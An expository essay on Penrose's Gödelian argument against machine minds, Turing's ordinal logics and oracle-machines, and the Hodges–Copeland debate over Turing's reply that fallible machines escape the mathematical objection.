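# Andrew Hodges on Roger Penrose's Gödel argument and Turing's answer to the mathematical objection

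## The argument from Gödel's theorem against machine minds

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human understanding. He based the argument on a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician whose 1936 work defined computation precisely, had met the same argument in the 1940s. He called it the "mathematical objection" and rejected it. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, holds that the same questions troubled both men but that they gave opposite answers.

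Hodges took his doctorate under Penrose in 1975, in twistor theory, which is Penrose's attempt to unify gravity and quantum mechanics by describing space and time through the geometry of a different, "twistor" space. He went on working in that programme at Oxford, as Wadham College's *Andrew Hodges* records, and in 1983 published the biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma*. In *Twistor Diagrams*, he describes his physics and his historical writing as technically separate, but with an "underlying connection" in his interest in Penrose's theory of uncomputability in physics. In a Hamburg talk, *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, Hodges (2000) said that nearly all scientists shared Turing's assumptions, while Penrose's views were "widely considered (though not by me) to be absurd". This suggests that he is sympathetic to Penrose, but not that he thinks Penrose is right.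 In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he and most experts still consider Penrose's claim incorrect.

### Formal systems and machines

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough that a machine could check any proof in it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, but Gödel showed that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic is complete.

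For any such system F he constructed an arithmetical statement, the Gödel sentence G(F), that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Suppose F did prove it. Because a proof is finite, F is strong enough to confirm by calculation that this one exists, so F would also prove that G(F) is provable. That amounts to the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true. Much of the later dispute depends on the assumption that F is consistent, because Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

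A Turing machine, Turing's 1936 model of a purely mechanical procedure, is equivalent to a computer program with unlimited storage. Some programs finish, or "halt", while others run for ever, such as one that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. A machine can print the theorems of a formal system one after another, and logicians can recast any theorem-printing machine as a formal system, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. A procedure is sound if it never gives a false answer, even if it sometimes gives no answer.

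### The proof with Turing machines

*Shadows of the Mind* states Gödel's theorem in terms of halting. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, restate the short proof.

Number all the computations that take a single whole number as input, and write C_q(n) for computation q running on input n. Let A be a procedure for recognising computations that never halt. It takes a pair of numbers (q, n), and if it halts, we take this to mean that C_q(n) never halts. Assume that A is sound.

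1. If A halts on (q, n), then C_q(n) never halts. This is just what soundness means here.
2. Use the same number twice: if A halts on (n, n), then C_n(n) never halts.
3. A applied to (n, n) depends on only one number, so it is itself one of the computations on the list. Call its number k. For every n, C_k(n) is the same computation as A on (n, n).
4. Put n = k. Then C_k(k) is the same computation as A on (k, k).
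5. If C_k(k) halted, A would halt on (k, k), and by step 2 C_k(k) would never halt. That is a contradiction, so C_k(k) never halts.
6. A on (k, k) is that very computation, so A never halts on it, and never delivers the true verdict that C_k(k) runs for ever.

Adding the missing verdict to A by hand only produces a different procedure, with its own k and its own gap. Feferman sums up the theorem, which is not in dispute, as "soundness of A implies incompleteness of A". He found several technical slips in the surrounding chapters, and Penrose accepted the corrections, but both men agreed that they do not undermine Penrose's main argument.

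The argument depends on A being sound. Suppose instead that A halts on every pair of inputs. Then A halts on (k, k), which is supposed to mean that C_k(k) never halts. But C_k(k) is the same computation as A on (k, k), so it does halt, and anyone who "saw" that it runs for ever would be wrong. Our grounds for believing that C_k(k) runs for ever are therefore exactly as strong as our grounds for trusting A.

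### From the theorem to the mind

Penrose came to the argument as a graduate student. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, Penrose (1996) recalls that he held a view close to what people now call strong AI until he sat in on a Cambridge logic course in 1952–53. He had feared that Gödel's theorem put some truths beyond human reason, but he concluded from the course that Gödel shows how to get beyond any set of rules one trusts.

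The version in *The Emperor's New Mind* is a reductio. Suppose that all mathematicians decide what is true by following the same algorithm. Mathematicians, Penrose wrote, "do not bow down to the authority of some obscure rules"; they insist on steps that reduce to something simple and obvious. So the algorithm cannot be obscure, and they must be able to see that it is valid. But then they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that the sentence is true, although the algorithm cannot establish this. Penrose concluded that no such algorithm exists.

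The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (1990), in *An undefended flank*, called the step about obscure rules a non sequitur. Mathematicians' standards for checking a proof can be known even if the program that produces their behaviour is far too complex to survey. A child can master long division without knowing anything about the neurons that carry it out. The philosopher David Chalmers (1990), in *Computing the thinkable*, also objected to the appeal to "seeing". He argued that people accept Gödel sentences because they have a built-in faith that their mathematical systems are consistent, and that a programmer could build the same faith into a machine.

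*Shadows of the Mind* states the premises more carefully. Let A now be all the methods mathematicians have for establishing that computations never halt. Suppose that A is sound, and that mathematicians can know both what A is and that it is sound. Then they can follow the six steps above and conclude that C_k(k) never halts. A does not yield that conclusion, so A did not include all their methods. Penrose infers that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

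The word "knowably" is important. The 1989 book concluded that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, but this conclusion leaves room for an algorithm that is unsound, or for one that is sound but that nobody could know to be sound. To draw a conclusion about the mind from the theorem, Penrose needs both the premise that the algorithm is sound and the premise that we can know it is. Nearly all the serious criticism is directed at one of these premises.

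McDermott attacks the assumption of soundness. He accepts Penrose's conclusion but finds it harmless, because "no one in his right mind" would suppose that mathematicians embody a sound algorithm. Turing gave a similar answer, that machines may make mistakes as mathematicians do. Penrose replies that he is talking about what mathematicians can perceive in principle, once they have corrected their mistakes.

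The objection about knowability applies even if Penrose is granted an idealised mathematician. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, asks the reader to imagine a program the size of the New York telephone book that reproduces such a mathematician's output. Even if people could know that each rule the mathematician consciously relies on is sound, nobody could understand the whole program well enough to know that it produces only correct proofs. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, likewise accepts that no "knowably sound" system captures human reasoning, and adds that people may well be unable to determine whether a system as complex as the brain is consistent.

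Penrose had tried to close this gap with what he called the central new argument of the book. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to human beings. Without knowing whether this is true, a mathematician can reason that if it is, then F is sound, and so is F′, the system formed by adding the supposition to F. The Gödel sentence of F′ would then be true but not provable in F′. But the mathematician has just derived that sentence from the supposition, and F′ should contain such derivations, so Penrose concludes that the supposition is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports Chalmers's objection that the reasoning assumes we know that we are sound, and that this assumption leads to contradiction by itself, without F. Penrose answers that the contradiction disappears if the beliefs in question concern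 only whether particular computations halt.

The case against Penrose's simpler argument is about as strong as any in philosophy. The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out axioms for formal provability, for truth and for what an idealised mind can prove. He grants Penrose that the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the universe has particles. Even so, results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that these axioms cannot be used to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner treats Penrose's new argument of 1994 separately, because it requires a stronger theory of truth.

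Penrose calls the unknowable algorithm far-fetched but does not claim to have excluded it by logic alone. It would have to deal correctly with problems that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory and were of no use to our remote ancestors, so he finds it hard to see how natural selection could have produced it, or how AI researchers could build it on purpose. He thinks selection is more likely to have favoured a general capacity to understand. Recent AI bears on this argument from plausibility. Aaronson observes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks well defined enough to judge, and that their ability to discuss Gödel's theorem came as a by-product of general training. These systems do not affect Penrose's formal conclusion, since nobody knows them to be sound, but they make it harder to maintain that a general capacity that selection could favour must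 be non-computational.

### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem than Penrose did. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. He allowed that both might be true. If an idealised mind can prove only true statements, and the statements it can prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system, then by the incompleteness theorem that system cannot prove some true statement. It cannot prove the statement's negation either, since the negation is false. The mind can therefore prove neither, so the statement is absolutely undecidable.

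Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he had proved it. If a finite rule did generate all our mathematics, he said, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. Gödel deliberately left this possibility open, and Putnam later raised it as an objection to Penrose. Gödel also thought that if the mind does surpass every machine, its working cannot be reduced to that of the brain, which he took to be a finite machine of neurons and their connections.

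The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas dropped the "either/or" and argued in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961) that minds are not machines. For any machine proposed as a model of the mind, he said, one can construct a Gödel sentence that a human being can see to be true but the machine cannot prove. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that this method fails if the machine is too complicated for Lucas to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him. As Putnam reads him, Lucas concluded that the mind is a mystery that brain science can do little to explain.

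Penrose accepts that minds can do things machines cannot. As Hodges summarises him, he also holds that the mind has a physical basis, so if it does something uncomputable, physical law must contain something uncomputable for the brain to use. Penrose looks for it in the still unknown laws of reduction, the change a quantum state undergoes on measurement. This inference to new physics is his own addition to the Gödel argument, and it is open to every doubt about that argument as well as any about the inference itself.

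### Why Penrose chose Gödel's theorem

Hodges thinks critics often miss why Penrose bases a theory of the human mind on mathematics that few people can follow. All human beings show understanding, and Gödel's work serves to "concentrate and purify" the concept by removing the external world, language, emotions and anything else that confuses the question. On this reading, the logician is only a convenient example. Lucas gave a similar answer to the complaint that his argument applied only to people able to grasp Gödel's proof. He said that such people merely make it more obvious that they are not machines.

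The choice also helps Penrose because mathematics is one of the few areas where anyone would be tempted to call human judgement sound, so the soundness premise is more plausible there than in conversation or chess. But mathematical insight has to be the same capacity that people have in the rest of their lives, which is open to doubt. McDermott complains that Penrose assumes a single attribute, consciousness, behind insight, awareness and free will, and wonders where that leaves five-year-old children. Butterfield suspects that "consciousness" is an umbrella term for capacities that could occur separately. If he is right, even a sound argument about mathematical insight would establish nothing about the others.

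## Intuition and the oracle: whether Turing changed his mind

Turing completed his doctoral thesis at Princeton under the logician Alonzo Church in 1938 and published it the next year as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He wanted to know how far a mathematician can get around Gödel's theorem by adding the missing truths to a formal system as new axioms. Hodges thinks Turing was already studying the question Penrose later raised, so it matters what the thesis implies about the mind and whether Turing later gave up that view.

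### Ordinal logics

Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic (T₀) can add as an axiom the statement that it is consistent, which is equivalent to its Gödel sentence. This gives a stronger system, T₁, which is incomplete in the same way, so the same step leads to T₂, T₃ and so on. One can then pool the axioms of all these systems into a single system, T_ω. Here ω (omega) is the first infinite ordinal; the ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers. T_ω is incomplete too, so the same step gives T_ω+1. Turing called a scheme of this kind an ordinal logic, and asked whether every problem has a solution in some system far enough along.

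Turing found a partial answer, but it is weaker than it looks. It concerns statements that every whole number has some property that a calculation can check; Fermat's last theorem is equivalent to one. The logician Philip Welch explains in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* (2012) that Turing proved that every true statement of this form is provable in some system at stage ω+1. However, a machine can handle an infinite ordinal only through a finite description, and each infinite ordinal has many descriptions. Turing built the description from the statement itself. If the statement is true, the description is valid and the system proves the statement. A false statement produces an invalid description and an inconsistent system, which proves everything.

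To trust the proof, one must already know that the description is genuine, and in general that is harder to find out than whether the original statement is true. Turing said that the theorem was "of no value", because anyone who proved Fermat's last theorem in this way would really be assuming it. He also found that two descriptions of the same ordinal can lead to systems that prove different things. According to *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012), such a hierarchy can be complete or independent of the choice of descriptions, but not both. Some twenty years later Feferman used stronger axioms than Turing's and found sequences of systems that prove every truth of arithmetic, but finding such a sequence is no easier than telling genuine descriptions from bogus ones.

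### Intuition, ingenuity and the oracle

Turing divided mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity consists in arranging propositions and diagrams so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. In a formal system the rules are fixed in advance, so ingenuity is needed only to choose which steps to take, and a machine can replace it by searching through all possible proofs. Before Gödel, some people had hoped that rules could replace intuition as well. Turing accepted that this was impossible, and wanted a logic that would show exactly where intuition is used. In an ordinal logic, the mathematician needs intuition only to recognise that a description names an ordinal, and the rest is mechanical.

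The oracle appears in a short section of the thesis, where Turing supposes that we have "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems". Number-theoretic problems here are those of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that …". An oracle-machine follows a table of rules like any Turing machine, except that in one special state it asks the oracle a question and goes on in one of two ways, depending on the answer. Turing then repeats the diagonal argument of his 1936 paper to show that no oracle-machine can decide, for every oracle-machine, whether it will go on printing figures for ever. Some problems therefore cannot be solved even with the oracle. Welch describes the device as an aside that Turing never used again in the thesis. It has since become central to computability theory, where logicians use it to compare the difficulty of uncomputable problems.

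Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician who had introduced Turing to logic, wrote in 1955 that the oracle resembles a mathematician "having an idea". Hodges thinks this goes too far. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Alan Turing*, he points out that the oracle can immediately determine how any Turing machine will behave, which no human could do. Turing also proved that oracle-machines are incomplete too, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that an oracle captures intuition completely. Hodges suggests that Newman's remark better fits a different oracle, later in Turing's thesis, which recognises genuine descriptions of ordinals.

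Hodges's claim about the thesis is fairly modest. He says Turing was interested in uncomputable steps as part of studying how people see truths they have not reached mechanically. Turing did not say what the brain is doing at such a moment, and Hodges admits that "we have no idea" what Turing would have answered in 1938.

### Hodges's two dates

After the war Turing argued that a computer could rival the brain, but when he was young he had been absorbed by questions that cast doubt on the idea of a mechanical mind. Hodges has given two dates for this change of direction. In his 1983 biography he dated it to the completion of Turing's 1936 paper, after which Turing worked mostly on how much machines can do. A reason for the change can be found in the paper, which described a universal machine that can do the work of every other Turing machine.

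In *Turing: A Natural Philosopher* (1997), Hodges moved the date of Turing's change of mind to about 1941. He places the thesis in the earlier phase, when Turing had analysed how the mind follows rules and was turning to what it does without them. During the war, Turing led the work on German naval messages enciphered with the Enigma machine at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where mechanical methods overtook human guessing and judgement. Hodges suggests that this persuaded Turing that a machine could be complex enough to seem to follow no rule, and that intuition was therefore computable. Valor Yébenes (2024), in *Alan Turing and the origin of artificial intelligence*, likewise holds that building the codebreaking machines led Turing to consider simulating human thought.

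Hodges's evidence is mostly about vocabulary and topics:

- The word "brain" does not occur in Turing's logical writing of the late 1930s.
- From 1941 he discussed with colleagues how to mechanise chess and other intelligent activities, and he began to speak of the brain.
- In his 1946 design for a computer he wrote that a machine might show intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes".
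- In a 1948 report he set himself the problem of giving machines "initiative". Hodges thinks this word does the work that "intuition" had done in the thesis, except that Turing now expected to get it from computable processes, such as networks that change with training.

### Copeland's case against a change of mind

The philosopher Jack Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, replies that there is "no textual evidence whatever" for a change in Turing's thinking about the mind. He sees one line of thought running from 1936 onwards. In his 1936 paper, Turing defined an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s and remarked that it might still be possible to work out any given number of its figures, though this would from time to time take "an essentially new method".

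In a letter to Newman from about 1940, Turing restated the incompleteness results as "One cannot expect that a system will cover all possible methods of proof". In another letter from about the same time, he discussed Newman's view that the point of formal mathematics is to find proofs that a machine can check. If Newman meant one fixed machine, Turing wrote, then we must accept that we will never solve some problems. But if we imagine different machines that allow different proofs, we can choose better and better ones and bring what is provable closer to what is true. The choice of machine "involves intuition". Copeland thinks this anticipates Turing's post-war view of learning, in which a mind that finds a new method of proof becomes, in effect, a different machine. He also thinks Turing stopped talking about intuition because he had begun to explain something he had earlier left unexplained.

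Copeland also consulted the mathematician Peter Hilton, a wartime colleague and close friend of Turing's. Hilton said that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, "he concealed the fact very effectively". He also objected to Hodges's account of the codebreaking, and would never have said that the codebreakers carried out mechanical methods "unthinkingly" or that the results were unforeseen.

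This weakens Hodges's case less than it seems to. Turing wrote the letters before 1941, so they cannot rule out a change of mind that year, and Hodges's dating predicts that Turing would still have relied on intuition in 1940. The letters also don't settle whether a machine could make the intuitive choice. Hilton knew Turing as a wartime colleague, so he was a better judge of what Turing said at Bletchley than of what Turing had believed in Princeton.

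Some of Hodges's evidence is weak too. It is hardly surprising that papers on mathematical logic do not mention the brain, and *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?* (2002) quotes an essay from Turing's youth that does. The thesis also supports Copeland where Turing writes that intuitive judgments are "often but by no means invariably correct". Turing had therefore accepted before the war that intuition is fallible, and his later answer to the mathematical objection depends on that fallibility.

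The change in what Turing wrote about is well documented, and Copeland agrees that "intuition" dropped out and learning took its place. There is no such record of a change in what he believed, since no surviving text quoted by Hodges or Copeland has Turing saying before the war that intuition is uncomputable, or saying later that he had abandoned that idea. Hodges acknowledged the uncertainty in 1997 by introducing the turning point of 1941 with the words "My guess is". That year is a reasonable guess for the start of Turing's interest in machine intelligence, but a much less secure one for a change of mind, because Turing may never have held the view he is supposed to have given up.

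### Whether an oracle-machine is a machine

Copeland and Hodges also disagree about what Turing meant by an oracle-machine. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland treats it as a digital computer with an extra basic operation, which a "black box" performs by unspecified means. He notes that in 1936 Turing had not explained how to implement the basic operations of an ordinary Turing machine either. On this reading, engineers might one day build an oracle-machine, and the brain might be one, in which case the mind would be a computing machine that no Turing machine could simulate.

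Hodges accuses Copeland of cutting one of Turing's sentences short. Copeland quoted Turing as declining to go any further into the nature of the oracle, but left out the words that followed, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". The paper on O-machines ends the quotation at the same place. Turing did call the oracle-machine a "new kind of machine" in his next sentence, but Hodges replies that Turing also used the word "machine" for things that are only partly mechanical. The choice-machines of the 1936 paper, for instance, stop and wait for a human operator to decide what they do next. Turing's term for something wholly mechanical was "automatic machine".

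The rest of the thesis supports Hodges. Turing defined a purely mechanical process there as "one which could be carried out by a machine", and he held that such processes can calculate exactly what is computable. If oracle-machines were machines in this sense, that claim would be false.

Hodges also relies on Church, who reviewed the 1936 paper in 1937, while Turing was with him in Princeton. Church wrote that a sequence is computable if one can devise a machine to write it out, "occupying a finite space and with working parts of finite size". He treated a human calculator with pencil and paper as just one example of such a machine. Copeland holds that the Church–Turing thesis covers only what a human clerk can do by rote, and does not rule out machines with basic operations that no clerk could perform. It is hard to see how Church's wording allows for such machines, and he repeated it in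 1940, when he was familiar with oracles. But Hodges concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Turing neither endorsed nor contradicted Church's wording.

Hodges has much the better case on what Turing meant. Whether an oracle could physically exist is a separate question, and on that Hodges and Copeland are closer than their tone suggests. Hodges agrees that nobody should assume without investigation that the physical world is computable, but he objects to the use of Turing's name to promote a new technology. Copeland and his colleague Diane Proudfoot suggested in 1999 that an oracle might work by measuring an electrical quantity to unlimited precision. Copeland's reading still has followers. *Turing or Cantor* (2026) lists oracle-machines and choice-machines as the first models of computation to go beyond the Turing machine.

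### Penrose and the cautious oracle

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose admits that his argument works against oracle-machines "almost without change", so an oracle in the brain would not give him what he needs. The six-step proof requires only that the procedure A be sound and belong to the same list of procedures that it tests, so A need not be an ordinary Turing machine. If every procedure on the list may consult the same oracle, the steps still work. They rule out a machine whose oracle solves the halting problem for Turing machines, then one whose oracle solves the halting problem for those machines, and so on upwards.

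Penrose calls this conclusion "rather alarming". He replies that human understanding need not be as powerful as any oracle-machine, since people need not be able to solve every case of the halting problem. The physics of the brain could be "just different". Copeland doubts that this helps. Logicians have found uncomputable problems that are easier than the halting problem, but even if the mind has an oracle for one of these, Penrose's argument also applies to machines with that oracle. Copeland concludes that whatever level of computational power Penrose assigns to the mind, the same argument will rule it out.

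I think this objection does most harm to Penrose's step from logic to physics.

The argument excludes any procedure that mathematicians could know to be sound, computable or not, so uncomputable physics alone does not explain how they escape it. The problem may be the idea of knowing that one's own methods are sound, which is where Putnam and Chalmers had already looked for it.

Penrose returned to the problem in *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind* (2016), a chapter of *The Once and Future Turing*, which Hodges edited with the logician S. Barry Cooper. Penrose recalls hearing Newman lecture on Turing's ordinal logics in 1955, and proposes a "cautious oracle" that is closer to human abilities than Turing's. Given a mathematical statement, it may answer "true" or "false", and any such answer is correct. It may also say that it cannot tell, or ponder forever. This proposal meets Hodges's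 complaint that Turing's oracle is too powerful to be human.

Diagonalization still defeats it, provided that the oracle accepts questions about machines that consult it. We can number all such machines and build a machine M that, given a number n, asks the oracle whether machine n runs for ever on input n. If the oracle answers "true", M stops. If it gives any other response, or none, M runs for ever.

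M is on the list, at number k. When M runs on k, it queries the oracle about its own behaviour. M stops if the oracle answers "true" and runs for ever if it answers "false", so either answer is wrong. An oracle that never errs must therefore reply that it does not know or never reply. In both cases M runs for ever, and anyone who trusts the oracle can see this, although the oracle cannot affirm it. Letting the oracle withhold an answer does not affect the argument, because the original proof already allowed A to give no answer.

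Penrose (2012) concludes in *Foreword to A Computable Universe* that understanding involves a never-ending ability to "stand back" and contemplate whatever structure one was considering before. Turing's ordinal logics grow in much the same way, since each new system comes from reflecting on the one before it. Penrose admits that it is "hard to imagine" how a physical theory could incorporate such an ability.

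## Turing's answer: machines, like mathematicians, may make mistakes

Turing came back to the mathematical objection in most of his postwar writing on machine intelligence. His usual reply was that Gödel's theorem limits only machines that must never give a wrong answer, and that mathematicians give wrong answers too. Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004) contains all but the first of these texts. The passages are short and do not all make the same point, which is partly why Hodges and Copeland read them so differently.

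### From chess to fair play

The first text is Turing's 1946 design for the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer for the National Physical Laboratory in London. Turing wrote that a machine could easily play chess, but only badly, because good chess requires intelligence and his machine had none. But he saw "indications" that it could display intelligence if one accepted the risk of occasional serious mistakes, and he thought it could then probably play "very good chess". He did not explain what the indications were or why displaying intelligence would risk mistakes.

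Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, says the remark "could have made no sense to anyone reading this report". He thinks it was already an answer to Gödel, which Turing explained only in a lecture the following year. Copeland's plainer explanation is that Turing was probably thinking of heuristic search, which examines only the most promising possibilities. Such a search is much faster than a full one but sometimes gives a wrong answer, as Turing knew from the bombe, his codebreaking machine.

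Copeland's explanation fits chess better. The game has a finite number of positions, so a machine with enough time and storage could work through them all, and Gödel's theorem would not prevent this. Turing made this point about finite puzzles in general in 1954. A chess machine makes mistakes because it is short of time, but more time would not close the gap Gödel found. Still, Turing may have had both problems in mind in 1946, because in the lecture he moved from one to the other within a page.

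He gave that lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. He put the objection in terms of his own 1936 result that, for certain logical systems, a machine that tries to sort provable formulae from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer. The objector says that a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

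Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its designers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. We overlook their blunders and give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Several theorems, he said, show almost exactly that, but they don't show how intelligent a machine can be if it is not expected to be infallible.

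The word "almost" matters because the theorems show that a machine that never errs must sometimes give no answer, which is not the same as being stupid. Turing accepted this in a talk of about 1951, where he compared a machine that searches forever for a proof with the mathematicians who had worked for centuries on Fermat's last theorem.

In his 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", Turing listed five reasons why people assume that machines cannot be intelligent, and Gödel's theorem was the fourth. He answered that the argument "rests essentially on the condition that the machine must not make mistakes", and that intelligence does not require avoiding mistakes. His example was the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a boy. Asked at school to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, Gauss is supposed to have written 483 at once, having seen a formula for sums whose terms go up in equal steps.

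Turing then imagined a teacher setting several such sums, followed by one that begins 23 + 34 + 45 and ends at 199, but in which the ninth term is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might not notice the change and use his formula, which would give 1,887 instead of 1,888. Slower children, adding term by term, would probably get it right. The example shows that intelligence can lead to mistakes, since Gauss goes wrong by using the same shortcut that shows his intelligence.

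### What happens to the proof

Turing's reply works because the six-step proof depends on the procedure A being sound. Without that assumption, A may halt on (k, k), indicating that C_k(k) never halts. But C_k(k) is the same computation as A on (k, k), so it does halt. A has made a mistake, and there is no contradiction. The proof then shows only that A gives either a wrong answer or no answer on (k, k). If a mathematician is also a procedure of this kind, there is some question that he too will answer wrongly or not at all, and he may not know which question it is.

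Allowing errors does not remove the limit. Suppose a machine answered every question about halting and got only finitely many wrong. We could give it a list of corrections, and it would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So a machine that always answers must make infinitely many mistakes. Fallibility is also no sign of intelligence, since a machine that tossed a coin for each answer would escape the objection too. Turing saw this, and in the talk of about 1951 he dismissed a machine that makes all possible statements sooner or later, because its verdicts would be "quite worthless".

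Allowing a machine to make mistakes also raises the problem of inconsistency. If a formal system of the usual kind proves that a computation never halts when it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. A fallible machine must therefore avoid drawing every consequence of what it believes. Turing touched on this in 1950, when he wrote that a learning machine's reasoning need not satisfy "the most exacting logicians". He added that even if its rules did not exclude certain logical fallacies, the machine need not commit them, "any more than we are bound to fall over unfenced cliffs".

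Turing's reply answers the claim that Gödel's theorem rules out machine minds by showing that a mathematician could be a fallible procedure, but it does not prove that our minds are machines. In Hodges's reconstruction, Turing assumes that the brain is a discrete state machine, which moves step by step among a finite number of states. It follows that mathematicians can use only an algorithm, and that the algorithm must sometimes fail. But the objector denies that the brain is such a machine. A list of theorems proved by machines would not settle the question either, because the objection is about every possible sound procedure.

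### The replies of 1950

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper Turing published in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1950, gives the objection its name. Turing asks us to put to a machine a question about another machine, suitably related to it: will that machine ever answer "Yes" to any question? He says that the first machine will either answer wrongly or never answer. He then makes three separate replies:

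1. Nobody has proved that the human intellect is free from such limits. People have only asserted it.
2. We feel superior when we know that a machine's answer is wrong, but we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased about it.
3. We can feel superior only to the one machine we have caught out. Some people may be cleverer than that machine, but another machine may be cleverer than they are.

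Turing did not think the lack of proof was enough to dismiss the objection, so he went on to discuss the feeling of superiority. His remark about other machines is a good answer to someone who boasts that people are cleverer than machines, but it would not have stopped Lucas, who needs to defeat only whatever machine someone proposes as a model of his mind, not all machines at once.

Hodges thinks that Turing dealt with the objection "rather more weakly" in this paper than in his earlier ones, and the comparison supports him on the subject of error. In 1947 and 1948 Turing said outright that the theorems apply only to machines that must be infallible, and that intelligence does not require infallibility. In 1950 he still mentioned wrong answers when he stated the theorem, but in his reply he used human error mainly to deflate our pride. His demand for a proof about the human intellect is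 new, however, and puts more pressure on the objector than his other replies.

Under another heading in the paper, Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", which are mechanical or electrical faults, from "errors of conclusion", which are false statements. The fallibility reply needs this distinction to answer the possible objection that a machine cannot make mistakes because it only follows its rules. A machine in perfect order could type "0 = 1" repeatedly. More usefully, it might draw general conclusions from experience, and some of these would be false. Hodges's judgement is therefore fair for the passage on the mathematical objection but a little harsh for the paper as a whole.

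### Fair play and the imitation game

The 1950 paper is famous for the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Hodges argues that the game began as the fair-play argument, to which the 1950 version "merely added dramatic detail". Fair play requires us to judge a machine by the standard we apply to people. The game enforces this by hiding from the judge which is the machine.

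The earlier texts give this some support. In 1947 Turing asked for fair play in testing a machine's "I.Q.", and said that a machine needed contact with people, just as a mathematician needs training. The 1948 report describes a version of the game restricted to chess. In 1950 he said that people who hold the mathematical objection would mostly accept the game as a basis for discussion. But he introduced the game there to replace the question "Can machines think?", and did not say that he devised it in response to Gödel. Hodges is clearly right that fair play and the game rest on the same principle, and it is reasonable to infer that one grew out of the other.

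In 1947 Turing worried that people would not forgive a machine's mistakes. But in his 1950 imitation game, the machine's "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine, so he expected it to make mistakes on purpose.

The imitation game is a poor way to detect the limit that Gödel and Turing had found. The judge would need a full description of a closely related machine to ask the question on which the machine must fail. Turing imagined computers that stored about a billion binary digits, and a judge with five minutes for questions. A machine could therefore win the game easily enough and still have the limitation on which the objection depends.

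### A mind that becomes a different machine

Copeland finds another reply in Turing's writings, which he calls the multi-machine picture of mind. On this picture, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but not to the same one throughout. If a mathematician can prove something that machine T cannot, then he is not T at that moment, but he may be a better machine. The picture makes more sense of Turing's 1950 remark that there may always be a cleverer machine, and it fits his wartime letter to Newman about choosing between machines that allow different proofs.

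Copeland's best evidence is Turing's talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing said that the danger of making mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's ability to sometimes find an entirely new method, and then immediately discussed machines that learn from experience. Copeland suggests that, for Turing, learning "ultimately defeats" the mathematical objection. A teacher might give the machine a better method whenever it makes a mistake, or the machine might search for better methods itself, perhaps with some random element. Either way, its instructions would change, and it would in effect become a different Turing machine.

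The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2003), in *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, also emphasises new methods. On his account, Turing believed there was no upper bound to the number of truths people could prove, because they could always invent new rules. A human mathematician's output would then not be a computable sequence. Piccinini thinks Turing hoped to program a computer that could also discover new rules, and so overcome the limits as mathematicians presumably do.

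However, Turing was stating his opponent's case in the passages that come closest to saying that people can settle any mathematical question. In 1947 he described a mathematician who finds new methods and eventually reaches a decision, added "This would be the argument", and began his reply with "Against it". In 1948 he listed the human ability to find ever more powerful methods among the reasons for doubting machine intelligence, and wrote only that people "seem" to have it. These passages are weak evidence that Turing thought human mathematics uncomputable, but they show that he took the discovery of new methods seriously, since he never denied that mathematicians find them.

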